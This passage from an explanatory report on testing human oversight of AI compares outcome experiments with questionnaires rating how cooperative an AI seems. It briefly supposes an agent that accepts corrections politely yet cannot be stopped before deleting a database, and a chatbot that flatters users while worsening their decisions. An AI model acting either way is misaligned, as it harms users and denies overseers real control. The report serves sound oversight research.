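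For a fair comparison, the person alone, the AI alone and the team should all face the same cases, or cases drawn at random from the same pool, with the same time limit and scoring rule. The person working alone should have their usual tools, and nobody should guide or correct the AI when it works alone. If letting the AI work alone would be dangerous, testers can use a simulator or old cases with known outcomes.

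These studies are expensive. Langer and colleagues note that they need people trained in research methods, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the studies. Small companies would struggle most. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. Providers and deployers might also divide the work. Providers could measure the AI alone and test typical overseers before sale, and deployers could run a smaller check with their own staff and workload.

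### Why ratings of cooperation can't replace the tests

A questionnaire would be much cheaper. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues published two in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (April 2026). The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how cooperative an AI seemed during a task, based on eight qualities of a good partner, such as being observable, reliable and directable. The Teaming Perception Scale covers the sense of being a team, the person's own contribution and how supportive the AI seemed.

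Three studies with 409 people tested the scales, using a cooperative card game, a language model and a decision-support system. Both scales distinguished between partners that cooperated well and those that cooperated badly, so the ratings carry some information. Versions for human partners let researchers compare an AI with a person.

But Attig and colleagues state that the scales measure people's perceptions and experiences of working together rather than the outcomes. A user might rate an AI agent as highly directable because it always responds politely to corrections, and still be unable to stop it before it deletes a database. A chatbot that flatters its users could score well for supportiveness while making their decisions worse.

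Impressions can also be badly wrong, as with the physicians who kept trusting the heart-sound AI while it failed. A company that used ratings of these impressions as its pass mark would have a reason to make its AI more likable instead of easier to oversee.

The ratings could still help explain why people avoid a system that passes every test. British doctors hardly used their AI stethoscopes, and a short questionnaire after the first month might have shown the researchers why.
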